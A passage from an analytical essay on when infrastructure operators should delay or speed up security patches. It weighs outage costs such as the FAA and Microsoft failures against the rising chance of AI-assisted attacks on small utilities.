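Hochstein (2026) points out in *Incidents in the news* that reports explicitly tied only the NSA's outage to security patching. Bank executives and the NSA had reportedly told Congress that the outages in general were related to fixing vulnerabilities. That may be true of other outages, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Microsoft and Apple both blamed changes to their own systems, which may not have been security patches.

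Microsoft's failure shows why testing can't remove the danger. The company began installing the faulty fix in the summer, but the defect caused no large outage until November, so a few days of tests would probably have missed it. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

The FAA's failure is a better guide to the damage an attack on infrastructure could do. The agency halted departures nationwide for just over four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years, and reported 12,462 cancelled flights that day. An attack that disabled the same network could do at least as much harm, and the attacker might also interfere with the recovery.

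### When a patch is more dangerous than waiting

A plant operator has to weigh the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of leaving the flaw open. Testing a patch before installing it is worthwhile only if

chance of attack during testing × damage from an attack < reduction in chance of a failed patch × damage from a failed patch.

Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping a plant, and a month of testing would lower that to 0.5%. If an attack and a failed patch would do equal damage, the operator should wait if the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw during that month is below 1.5%. If an attack would do five times as much damage, the threshold falls to 0.3%. An attack may well be worse, because staff usually know what a failed patch changed and can often undo it.

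AI raises the chance of an attack, which can make it sensible to patch sooner even though that will cause more outages. Operators can limit these outages by patching one of several identical machines first. They can also keep a spare controller with the old software ready to take over, though small utilities often can't afford one.

### Slower repair and harder targets than at banks

Plants that patch slowly also gain less time from restrictions on frontier models. If a plant installs patches once a year, a patch released at a random time waits six months on average. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months, so by the time the plant installs the patch, attackers may be able to download a model as capable as the one that found the flaw. A bank that patches within two weeks has usually finished long before such a model is available. During the plant's six-month wait,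 the time horizon of the best models would also grow about 2.4-fold at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

According to Martin, the British government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. An earlier project found hundreds of possible security problems on government networks. Finding so many flaws helps a bank that can fix them quickly, but a waterworks may be able to do little except disconnect the affected equipment until the next maintenance stop.

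Infrastructure operators have some advantages over banks. A waterworks can store water and run pumps by hand, whereas a large bank can't process millions of payments on paper. In one community hit by the July attacks, residents still had water because the water tower usually held a two-day supply. If workers can restore a pump within that time, an attack may cause expense and worry without interrupting the supply.

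These advantages depend on time and staff. A town that can send two workers to one pump may not have enough workers to run 16 sites by hand for a month. Electricity is harder to store than water, and a grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so grid operators have less time to respond. Specialised equipment and separate safety systems make a large power station a difficult target even for an attacker with a frontier model. The greater near-term danger is at small utilities with standard, internet-connected controllers, where AI could let a few attackers disrupt many sites at once.
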